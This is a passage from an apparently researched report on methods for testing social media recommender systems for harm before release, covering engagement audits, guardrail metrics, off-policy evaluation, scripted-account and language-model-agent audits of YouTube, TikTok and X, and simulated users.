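| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Authors' hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
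| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking kept people on the platform for longer, so it would have passed a test that measured only time spent, even though it gave people angrier political tweets than they wanted. The findings held after correction for testing 26 outcomes, and labels from GPT-4, a large language model, produced similar results.

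Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this loss of tweets by the other side. Asking people what they want can therefore reduce one harm while adding to another, and a tester will see this only by measuring both.

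The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and its third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person. A bad feeling after one tweet may not last. Tweet authors may already have learned to write what the algorithm rewards, in which case the chronological feed would be angrier too and the audit would understate the algorithm's effect. Because participants only rate the posts a ranking selects, a company could use this method to test a new ranking before any user has it as a feed.

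### Other signals and their effect on retention

Companies judge alternatives to ranking by engagement largely by retention, or whether users keep coming back. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platform leaders care most about retention in the long run and would give up a lot of engagement for it. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues agreed that ranking by predicted engagement retains more users than chronological ranking, and that adding other signals can retain even more.

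One such signal is a quality score, which rates an item regardless of who is viewing it. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had overtaken that of a holdout group. Launch tests typically run for one or two weeks, so a company relying on such a test would probably have made the wrong choice in both cases.

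A chronological feed can be a harmful baseline because it ranks posts without quality scores. In 2020 experiments, switching users to chronological ranking increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The standard feeds ranked by engagement but also demoted low-quality material.

Surveys about single items are another signal. Since few people answer them, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this, although one reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predictions and real answers. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better retention, but Cunningham and colleagues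 knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a live test on more than 10 million users, the model increased engagement by 5.2% and reduced violations of platform rules by 0.34%. Meta says retention improved but gives no figure.

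Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions and found that only one, about how likely people were to return for similar posts, improved predictions of who would come back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding predicted answers to the ranking score for 14 days reduced reported content by 1.36% and raised sessions per user by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. The gain in sessions is barely distinguishable from zero, and two weeks is too short to establish a long-term effect.

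Better retention also does not mean that users are better off. Someone who cannot stop watching diet videos might truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. These results indicate that companies can reduce some harmful exposure without losing users, but retention is not a substitute for measuring harm.

### An average that hides a minority

Suppose a new ranking shows 99% of users 0.3 fewer harmful items a day and the other 1% 25 more. The average change is

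0.99 × (−0.3) + 0.01 × 25 = −0.297 + 0.25 = −0.047

so the average user appears slightly better off. Among a million users, 10,000 now see 25 more harmful items every day. If everyone started at one harmful item a day, the common summaries would look like this:

| Harmful items per day | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 95th percentile | 1.0 | 0.7 |
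| Average among the most exposed 5% | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Average among the most exposed 1% | 1.0 | 26.0 |

The problem is visible only in the last two rows. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube has used a measure of this kind, citing a change meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it.

A tail measure needs a large sample, because the top 1% of a 20,000-person group is only 200 people. Moehring and colleagues therefore want long-term experiments to include extra minors and extra users from the top 1% and 0.1% by usage. A tail measure also does not identify the people in the top 1%, who might, for example, be mostly teenagers who have searched for diets.

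Testers should choose in advance which groups to analyse. If a harmless change undergoes 20 independent subgroup tests at the 95% standard, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A company that finds harm among teenagers in an unplanned search can plausibly dismiss it as a fluke, and a team that wants to launch can search for a group that benefited. Naming teenagers and the threshold beforehand prevents both. Some platforms at the workshop often saw large differences by country, age or level of use, while others thought these were rare.

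### Guardrail metrics

Teams can make a threshold a condition for launch by using a guardrail metric. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this. A success metric, such as minutes of music played, should improve, while a guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, must not worsen by more than a set margin. Spotify also checks all of these metrics for significant deterioration and runs quality checks on the experiment itself.

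A new version passes the guardrail test only if the data rule out harm above a set margin. Suppose the margin is a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the share of users who report bullying. A small test estimates a rise of 0.1 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.5. An ordinary test for harm would find no significant effect, and a careless team might launch. The new version fails the guardrail test because the rise could still exceed 0.2 points. Without this rule, a company could pass any safety check by running a test too small to detect a problem.

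Each added guardrail makes it harder for a harmless change to pass. If the change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% requires about a 98% chance on each guardrail, and therefore a larger test. For this reason, Schultzberg and colleagues want companies to write down the full decision rule before designing the experiment.

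Guardrails can also protect people on the other side of a market. Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform, tested recommendations designed to stop job-seekers from leaving. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports that the guardrails included the number of companies that left, in case the recommendations helped job-seekers but harmed employers.

### When a measure becomes a target

All these measures are proxies for something harder to observe. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a broad aim such as keeping users entertained is too vague to determine which post to show next. Platforms therefore optimise a proxy, which then tends to become less reliable, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. A recommender searches a huge pool for the items with the highest scores, so it finds those that score well without serving the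 original aim, and creators then learn to make more of them.

Survey answers can also be misleading measures. In Meta's Reels test, high ratings rose by 5.4%, but the company had trained the model on the same survey question, so part of the gain may reflect better prediction of the answer rather than a better experience. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers it can use to justify a controversial demotion of content. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

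Moehring and colleagues distinguish four uses of a metric: a company-wide goal, a team's goal for the year, a criterion for launch and a term in the ranking score. If one metric serves all four, there is no independent check on it. Companies can keep some measures out of both the ranking and the team's targets, and outsiders can run their own surveys, which require no access to platforms' data. Moehring and colleagues report that regulators in the UK and Australia already survey users regularly about their experiences online.

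## Testing on logged data and with scripted accounts

Once a company has chosen its measures, it can apply them in two ways without giving the new version to real users. It can use past records, which contain real people's reactions, to estimate how the new recommender would have performed. It can also run artificial accounts on the new version and record what they are shown, which lets it observe the behavior of a recommender that nobody has used.

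### Replaying held-out records

In the simplest offline evaluation, engineers train a new model on, say, the logs from January to May and hold back June. The model then ranks the posts available to each user in June, and the engineers count how often the posts the user liked land near the top. If 60 of 100 liked posts appear in the model's top ten, its hit rate is 60%.

Engineers can also use replay to reveal changes in exposure. They run the new ranking over old lists of candidates and count the hostile posts that enter each user's top ten. This requires labels for the posts but no reactions from users.

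Reactions are harder to replay, because the logs don't show how users would have reacted to posts that the old system never showed them. If a new model ranks such a post first, its score doesn't rise if the user would have enjoyed the post or fall if it would have upset them. Replay therefore favours models that resemble the old one.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation corrects for the old system's choices. The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, relies on some randomness in what the old system showed. The propensity is the probability that it would show a given item to a given user at that moment. If the new system would show an item more often than the old one did, each recorded reaction to that item counts for more:

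estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of impressions, or times the system showed an item. For impression i, xᵢ is the information the system had about the user, aᵢ is the item it showed, and rᵢ is the outcome, such as 1 for a complaint and 0 for none. The two π terms are the probabilities of showing that item under the new and old policies, and their ratio is the weight.

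Take a log of 10,000 impressions of two items, and a new policy that would show item B 70% of the time.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Complaints | 400 | 200 |
| Old probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weight | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| Weighted complaints | 150 | 700 |

The estimated complaint rate is (150 + 700) ÷ 10,000 = 8.5%, compared with 600 ÷ 10,000 = 6% now. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

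With two items and identical users, the formula is not needed, because weighting the complaint rates (5% for A and 10% for B) by the new policy's shares gives the same answer: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%. The formula is more useful when users differ. If the old system showed B mainly to people who enjoy arguments, the raw complaint rate for B would understate how often everyone else would complain. The weights correct for this only if the company recorded the probability for each user, rather than the overall 20%. If a recommender always shows its top-scoring item, there is no data on the other items to reweight, so companies have to add some randomness.

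### What the logs cannot show

The method becomes unreliable when the old system almost never showed an item. Suppose B had only 10 of the 10,000 impressions. Its weight would be 0.7 ÷ 0.001 = 700, so a single complaint about B would add 7 percentage points to the estimate. If 10% of people who see B complain, there is a 35% chance that the log contains no complaint about it, in which case the estimate would be about 1.5%. One complaint would give 8.5%, and two would give 15.5%.

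If the old system never showed B, the estimate would always be 1.5%, because the log would contain no impressions of B to weight. The new policy would appear to cut complaints from 5% to 1.5% while actually raising them to 8.5%. Engineers often cap the weights to make estimates steadier, but this hides the same harm. With a cap of 10, the average estimate in the ten-impression case would be about 1.6%. This matters for safety because risky changes often promote material that the old system rarely or never showed.

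The problem is worse for whole feeds, because ten posts can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The exact feed that a new ranking would produce may not appear in the log. Engineers can score each position separately, but only by assuming that a person's reaction to one post does not depend on the posts around it.

Logs also cannot show how people would change under the new policy. The 8.5% estimate assumes that people complain about B at the same rate when they see it three and a half times as often. They might grow tired of it, get used to it or leave, and creators might make more items like it. Under the new policy, a typical user would see B in 14 of 20 impressions. Only about two users in a million would see it that often by chance under the old policy, so even a huge log would include few of them. Studying such changes requires simulated users whose tastes shift over time.

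### Scripted accounts

A scripted account, or "sock puppet", is an artificial profile controlled by a program. The program first gives the account a history, for example by watching 100 videos of one political leaning. It then follows a rule, such as always playing the top recommendation, and records what the recommender offers at each step. Researchers label the recommendations and compare early steps with later ones, or one account with another. Outside researchers can test only versions already in use, but a company can run the same accounts on an unreleased version.

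A Facebook researcher tried a simple version of this test by hand. On February 4, 2019, the researcher opened an account as a resident of Kerala, India, and for three weeks followed every recommendation to join groups, watch videos and explore pages, as Frenkel and Alba (2021) report in *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*. *Facebook dithered in curbing divisive user content in India* (MPR News, 2021), an Associated Press story, reports that groups that had looked harmless filled with hate speech, rumours and graphic violence, and that the researcher described seeing more images of dead people in those weeks than in their whole life before.

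During the test, a militant attack in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought India close to war with Pakistan. The researcher acknowledged that the period was not typical but argued that it showed how such material could take over a feed in a crisis. Facebook said the test led to more rigorous analysis and to changes in its recommendations.

A second internal study, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", used new accounts that followed a few conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that recommendations for other pages became polarizing within a day. CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* dates the document to July 2019 and reports that after a few days Facebook was showing the test account only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content.

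These tests were good at finding problems, because one account was enough to show that the recommender could produce such a feed, but they could not show how many people received one like it. The press reports mention no comparison account that ignored the recommendations, so the India test does not separate Facebook's influence from the effect of a national crisis.

### The dispute over YouTube

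Much of the research with scripted accounts concerns whether YouTube leads viewers towards extremism. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that its recommender promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. However, Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019 that the recommender tended to favour mainstream media over fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026).

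In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues studied 349 channels from mainstream media and three other groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects, the "Alt-lite" of right-wing activists who reject the white-supremacist label, and the openly white-nationalist Alt-right. The team collected more than 2 million recommendations and simulated walks through them. Alt-lite content was easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but Alt-right videos were reachable only through channel recommendations, not video recommendations.

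The team also tracked people who commented on the two milder communities in 2017 but not on Alt-right channels. Of those it could still follow in 2018, about 12% commented on Alt-right channels that year, compared with under 4% of those who started on mainstream media channels. This is evidence that viewers moved towards extreme content, but they could have found it through friends, searches or other websites.

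Both 2019 studies examined recommendations for viewers without a watch history. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues instead trained 100,000 accounts, each on videos from one of five political leanings, from very left to very right. Each account then followed the "up next" recommendation for up to 20 steps. The first homepage video matched the account's leaning 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones.

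The recommendations became only slightly more extreme over successive steps. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones. The share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts received at least one such recommendation. A small share at each step can affect many accounts because the chances accumulate. For example, a 2% chance at each of 20 independent steps gives a 33% chance of at least one encounter.

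In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), real viewers installed a browser extension that recorded what they watched. In autumn 2020, only 3% of those who did not already subscribe to alternative or extremist channels watched a video from one because of a recommendation. A small minority with high levels of racial and gender resentment accounted for most viewing of these channels.

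*Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found that six of seven studies on extremism implicated the recommender. This count does not establish that the recommender leads viewers to extreme videos, because a study can find a path to those videos without showing that viewers follow it.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a small simulation, with 600 users, 600 items and five political topics, to show how both sets of findings could be true. The recommender suggested items that similar users had consumed. When users who started with one far-right item chose among recommendations at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, they consumed no more extreme content than they would have chosen from the full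 catalogue without a recommender.

This happens because extreme items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. A program that clicks on everything reaches those items, while most people skip them. The researchers call their model an "existence proof". It shows that the two kinds of evidence can coexist, but not that YouTube works this way. The model also keeps users' tastes fixed, so it cannot represent people becoming more extreme.

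### Counterfactual bots

To separate the algorithm's effect from a viewer's own choices, researchers need to know what the same viewer would have watched without following recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues approximated this using the recorded viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right videos.

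For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence of their tastes. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three chose by rule: the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The difference between the real path and a rule-based path estimates the viewer's own contribution:

preference = partisanship of the real path − partisanship of the recommended path

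If a far-right viewer's next videos average 0.20 on the partisan scale and the recommended ones average 0.12, the preference is the difference, 0.08, and the recommended videos are more moderate. A negative preference would mean the recommender pushed the viewer further right than they would have gone.

Across 1,304 paths, the rule-based bots watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for viewers of centrist material. Each additional far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so twenty more would widen it by roughly half to three quarters of a standard deviation. Another experiment, with far-left viewers, gave similar results.

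This is stronger evidence about the recommender's immediate effect than results from a bot that has no viewing history and clicks on everything. But the real people had already used YouTube, perhaps for years, so earlier recommendations may have helped shape the tastes that the method attributes to them alone. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. YouTube said those changes cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Researchers cannot recreate the earlier version to check whether Tufekci was right about it.

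Exposure is also only one step towards radicalisation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments in which just under 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube. Making the recommendations more partisan did not detectably polarise their attitudes in the short term, but the experiments could not rule out long-term effects or effects on small vulnerable groups.

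### Recent audits and language-model agents

Scripted accounts can also test whether a recommender treats political groups alike, but the results depend on how the test is designed. Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommendations had a right-wing bias. But Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) used six political personas and reported the opposite in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. Differences in profiles, labels or dates could explain the disagreement.

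*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 week-long tests that collected more than 280,000 recommendations. Partisan accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring one party before moving to TikTok's main feed. Republican accounts then received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than Democratic accounts did. Most of the difference in opposing content came from videos attacking the account's own party. Of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, 14.2% were anti-Democratic, while 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts were anti-Republican.

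Likes, views and follower counts did not explain the skew, but the team could not tell whether the cause was TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. It could classify only the videos with English transcripts, which made up about a quarter of the recommendations.

Bots that watch everything still don't behave like people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues instead used language-model agents to control 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas from US census data and a survey-based classification of political types. GPT-4o read the text of each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account used both X's algorithmic feed and its chronological feed of followed accounts.

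| Content | Change in exposure, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

Positive figures mean the algorithmic feed contained a larger share of such posts. An asterisk marks results the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

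Toxic posts were rare, so the 39.2% increase is a rise from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%. The overall direction agrees with the 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues, in which real users saw angrier tweets under engagement ranking. But the algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts that the agents did not follow, so the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

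Because the agents' instructions were fixed, the team could change one visible trait, such as the account's stated age, without changing the persona's behaviour. Changing the trait made no reliable difference on average. For individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and the effects went in both directions. The team treats these results as exploratory because each condition had only 20 accounts.

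The agents did not need to match people exactly for this comparison, since any constant bias in GPT-4o would affect both sides equally. The sizes of the differences between feeds are less certain, because if an agent likes the wrong posts, X personalizes its feed to the wrong preferences. All the accounts were also new, and the test took place around a presidential election. Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could run such agents in a sandbox to test algorithm changes before rollout. Simulating a whole population of agents that also respond to one another is more ambitious.

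### Counterfactual audit metrics

A feed may be narrow because the algorithm made it so or because the user only wants dog videos. Measures based on existing recommendations cannot distinguish between these causes. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how the recommendations would differ if the user had behaved differently or the system had learned from different data.

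An auditor first decides which changes to allow, such as altering up to five of a user's ratings. The auditor then records the next recommendation after each change and summarises the results in one number. Akpinar and colleagues define two such metrics.

**Reachability** is how high a user can raise the probability of being shown a particular item by making the allowed changes. Suppose a job site shows a particular nursing post with a probability of 0.01 to a shop worker who has retrained as a nurse. If the best five changes to her history raise this only to 0.02, the post is practically out of her reach, even though she is qualified for it.

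**Stability** is how little one user's recommendations depend on other users' behaviour. The auditor keeps one user's history fixed, changes the data of a limited number of other users, and measures the largest resulting change in that user's recommendations. A large change means that a small organised group could manipulate what others see. The auditor must choose how to measure the size of a change, since replacing one dog video with another matters less than replacing it with a political video. The test also requires retraining the recommender on the altered data, which a company can do before release but outsiders usually cannot.

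Both metrics cover only one user's next recommendation, but many harms build up over a long series of them. To test a longer series, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was longer, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not. A company could run the same test on dieting or self-harm videos and reject a new version of its recommender that takes longer than the old one to stop recommending them.

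## Simulating users with explicit behavioural models

Researchers can study how people's tastes might change under a new recommender by simulating users with equations. The equations specify what each simulated user likes, how the user chooses from a feed and how each choice alters the user's tastes. Researchers therefore know the simulated users' true preferences, which no platform can record for real users. But they have to choose the equations, and the results can depend more on that choice than on the recommender.

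### One round of a simulation

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, present an open-source Python package for building such simulations. It describes every user and every item by a list of numbers, one for each attribute. Suppose there are two attributes, family and politics. One user's actual preferences are 0.8 for family and 0.2 for politics. The recommender has no access to these numbers and starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. The holiday photo from the earlier example is 0.9 family and 0.1 politics, and the tax post is the reverse. A round then has five steps:

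1. The recommender scores each item by multiplying the user's estimated preferences by the item's attributes and adding the results. Both posts score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.
2. The recommender shows the user a set of items, usually those with the highest scores. Researchers can mix in random items to represent things people find on their own.
3. The user chooses according to actual preferences. These give the photo 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the tax post 0.26, so the user picks the photo.
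4. The recommender retrains on the choice. If its estimate moves to 0.6 for family and 0.4 for politics, the photo's score rises to 0.58 and the tax post's falls to 0.42.
5. The program records measures such as the accuracy of the predictions or the overlap between different users' choices.

In T-RECS, researchers can add a rule that changes users' actual preferences after each choice, or let creators adapt what they produce. They can also replace the ranking formula and keep the same users, so that any difference in the results comes from the formula. The simulation's rounds do not correspond to days or weeks, because T-RECS skips periods when nobody interacts with an item, so researchers cannot tell from the round number how long an effect would take to appear.

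Several older toolkits serve engineers more than social scientists. RecoGym, which simulates online advertising, was the first for training recommenders by reinforcement learning, a method that uses trial and error to increase a reward over time. Google's RecSim followed in 2019 and used the same approach. Its successor, RecSim NG, added tools for modelling uncertainty. RecLab compares recommenders with one another, and ML Fairness Gym tracks the fairness of automated decisions over many rounds. Buhayh and colleagues also list Siren, which simulates online news, and SMORES. Academic studies of societal effects have mostly not used such tools. Of the 15 studies that Lucherini and colleagues surveyed, 12 used code written from scratch, which makes errors harder to find and results harder to reproduce.

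### A preference loop by hand

A loop with one user and two topics is small enough to calculate by hand. The user's preference for topic A is p, which starts at 0.55, and the preference for topic B is 1 − p. The recommender fills a share s of the feed with topic A, and the preference then moves part of the way towards that share:

s = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

new p = p + r(s − p)

The squares make the recommender exaggerate the stronger preference, and r sets how much the feed changes the user. In the first round, s = 0.3025 ÷ (0.3025 + 0.2025) = 0.599, so a user who slightly prefers A gets a feed that is about 60% A. With r = 0.1, p rises to 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.049 = 0.555. The next feed then contains slightly more of A, which raises p again.

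| Round | p if r = 0.1 | Share of A in the feed if r = 0.1 | p if r = 0.01 | p if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

With r = 0.1, the user drifts towards A alone. A user who started at 0.45 would drift just as far towards B. With r = 0, p doesn't change and the feed stays at 60% A. People might also tire of what they see most, which a negative r would represent. At r = −0.1, p falls back to 0.50 and the feed becomes evenly balanced.

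The same recommender produces all of these outcomes. A company can look up its own ranking formula, but r is a property of people, and in this example the programmer chose its value. A simulation that ends with an extreme user is evidence about a real product only if there is separate evidence for the value of r.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a more general loop of this kind. In their simplest version, clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it lowers that interest by the same amount. They proved that, under broad conditions, interest in an item that the recommender keeps showing will eventually rise or fall past any limit. This happens even with random recommendations, though slowly. In their simulation, two standard learning algorithms chose five items at a time from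 a pool of 100, and both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five.

In this model, the recommender controls only the speed of the drift, unless it limits how often it shows each item, which requires a steady supply of new items. This is useful design advice if real interests reinforce themselves in this way, which the proof does not establish.

Behaviour can also converge when preferences stay fixed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with constant tastes who each consumed one new item per round. Users favoured items near the top of the list, so an item in tenth place had to seem more than six times as appealing as the first item to be chosen over it. The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and with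 an "ideal" one that ranked items by each user's true preferences.

The ordinary recommenders led similar users to consume more of the same items than the ideal one did, but users didn't enjoy the items correspondingly more. The effect was larger when the recommenders retrained every round instead of once. The users who benefited least from their recommendations also converged the most, so an average across all users would have understated the harm to them. Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in T-RECS, ran it 400 times per recommender instead of ten, and found the same broad pattern.

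### Probing a recommender with simple users

Testing a recommender may not require realistic simulated users. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) argue that modelling people well is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and suggest using deliberately simple users instead. Their example is a food recommender that might encourage people to eat dessert or might only reflect their taste for it. If a simulated user has no tastes and picks at random, any trend towards dessert must come from the recommender.

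The team used this method to look for popularity bias, a tendency to recommend items that are already popular. One test involved a large commercial recommender with a catalogue of millions of items. Each simulated user started with one random item and then chose 50 times at random from lists of ten. The team scored each item's popularity from 0 to 100, where 80 means more popular than 80% of the catalogue.

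| Starting item | Popularity at the start | Change at the first step | Popularity after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular quarter | 13.8 | +66.1 | 81.9 |
| Second quarter | 37.1 | +45.9 | 82.4 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | +20.1 | 82.9 |
| Most popular quarter | 88.4 | −1.5 | 84.0 |

Almost all of the movement happened at the first step, and the starting item barely affected where users ended up. Popularity then fell slightly on average, although it rose for about 41% of users. A test of the first recommendation alone would have found the bias but could have wrongly suggested that it would keep growing.

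Yao and colleagues also simulated users with a taste for popular or unpopular items. Users who liked popular items soon received the most popular ones in the catalogue, but those who avoided them ended up with items of middling popularity, and after 20 steps their recommendations still depended on the item they started with. So the recommender served one taste better than the other, which a test with only average users would have missed.

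A second test used a recommender trained on about a million film ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Popularity again jumped at first and then declined. Part of that decline may be an artefact, because each user chose 150 films from a catalogue of 3,952 without repeats and could have started to run out of popular ones.

Neither test covers the whole feedback loop. The recommenders updated their profile of each user after every choice, but the researchers did not retrain the underlying models during a run. They point out that commercial systems are also retrained much less often than people click. The results therefore describe how a new version behaves between retrainings.

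### Fairness over repeated retraining

In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) retrained recommenders 50 times to find out whether corrections for popularity bias last. In each round, every simulated user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and rated it about 4 out of 5. The program then added the ratings to the data and retrained the recommender. The team tested eight algorithms on four datasets of films, music and product reviews.

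Without a correction, nearly all the algorithms concentrated their recommendations on fewer items over time. On Epinions, a product review site, 8,485 users added about one rating per item in each round, so random recommendations would have raised the average item's popularity by the same amount. The popularity of the recommended items rose much faster. Some of the most accurate algorithms also recommended the smallest part of the catalogue, so a company that chose a version by accuracy alone could pick one that hides most small creators.

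The researchers then added two corrections that reorder the finished list. One moves less popular items up, and the other matches the mix of popular and unpopular items to the mix in the user's history. On a large film dataset, both reduced popularity bias for all 50 rounds, but only when the researchers gave them a high weight (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The corrections often had little effect on Epinions, where each user had rated a much smaller fraction of the items. The study measured fairness by comparing how well an algorithm finds relevant items among popular and unpopular ones. For one algorithm on Epinions, fairness worsened over time, and even a strongly weighted correction could have limited effect. A correction that works on one platform's data may therefore fail on another's.

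The finding that corrections can last is weaker than it looks, because the simulated users accept whatever is recommended. If a correction promotes an obscure song that nobody likes, the simulated users choose it as often as a good one, and their high ratings help keep it among the recommendations. Real listeners would skip it, and the next retraining would lower its ranking again. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users lack individual habits and that the patterns may be stronger or weaker in practice.

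### Estimating preference shifts before release

According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers can get a rule for how preferences change in two main ways. They can borrow one from existing theory, such as models of how opinions spread between people, or learn one from data. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning it from a platform's own logs. A company could then estimate, before deploying a recommender, how it would change what people want.

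Their main concern is recommenders trained for long-run reward. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of holiday photos and 30% of angry political posts, but seeing three angry posts would raise the rate for angry posts to 70%. Over ten posts, photos would bring 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks, and angry posts 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.8. Training a recommender to win the next click favours the photos. Training it to maximise total clicks favours the angry posts, because the first three lose some clicks but make the user more likely to click on later ones. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Engagement measures also give no warning, since they don't distinguish clicks that reflect an old preference from clicks that reflect one the recommender created.

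The method starts with a model of the user, built from logs of the lists each person saw and the items they chose. A neural network estimates the person's current preferences from this history. A fixed formula, the choice model, then turns these preferences into a predicted choice from the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the real choices. The choice model accounts for how common each kind of item was in the list, so a person's preferences do not appear to have changed if they click on more political posts only because the feed contains more of them.

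To test a new recommender, the company gives it a real user's history and has it produce a list of recommendations. The user model simulates a choice from the list, the program adds that choice to the history, and the cycle repeats. The company runs this simulation many times to forecast the user's preferences under the new recommender before anyone has used it.

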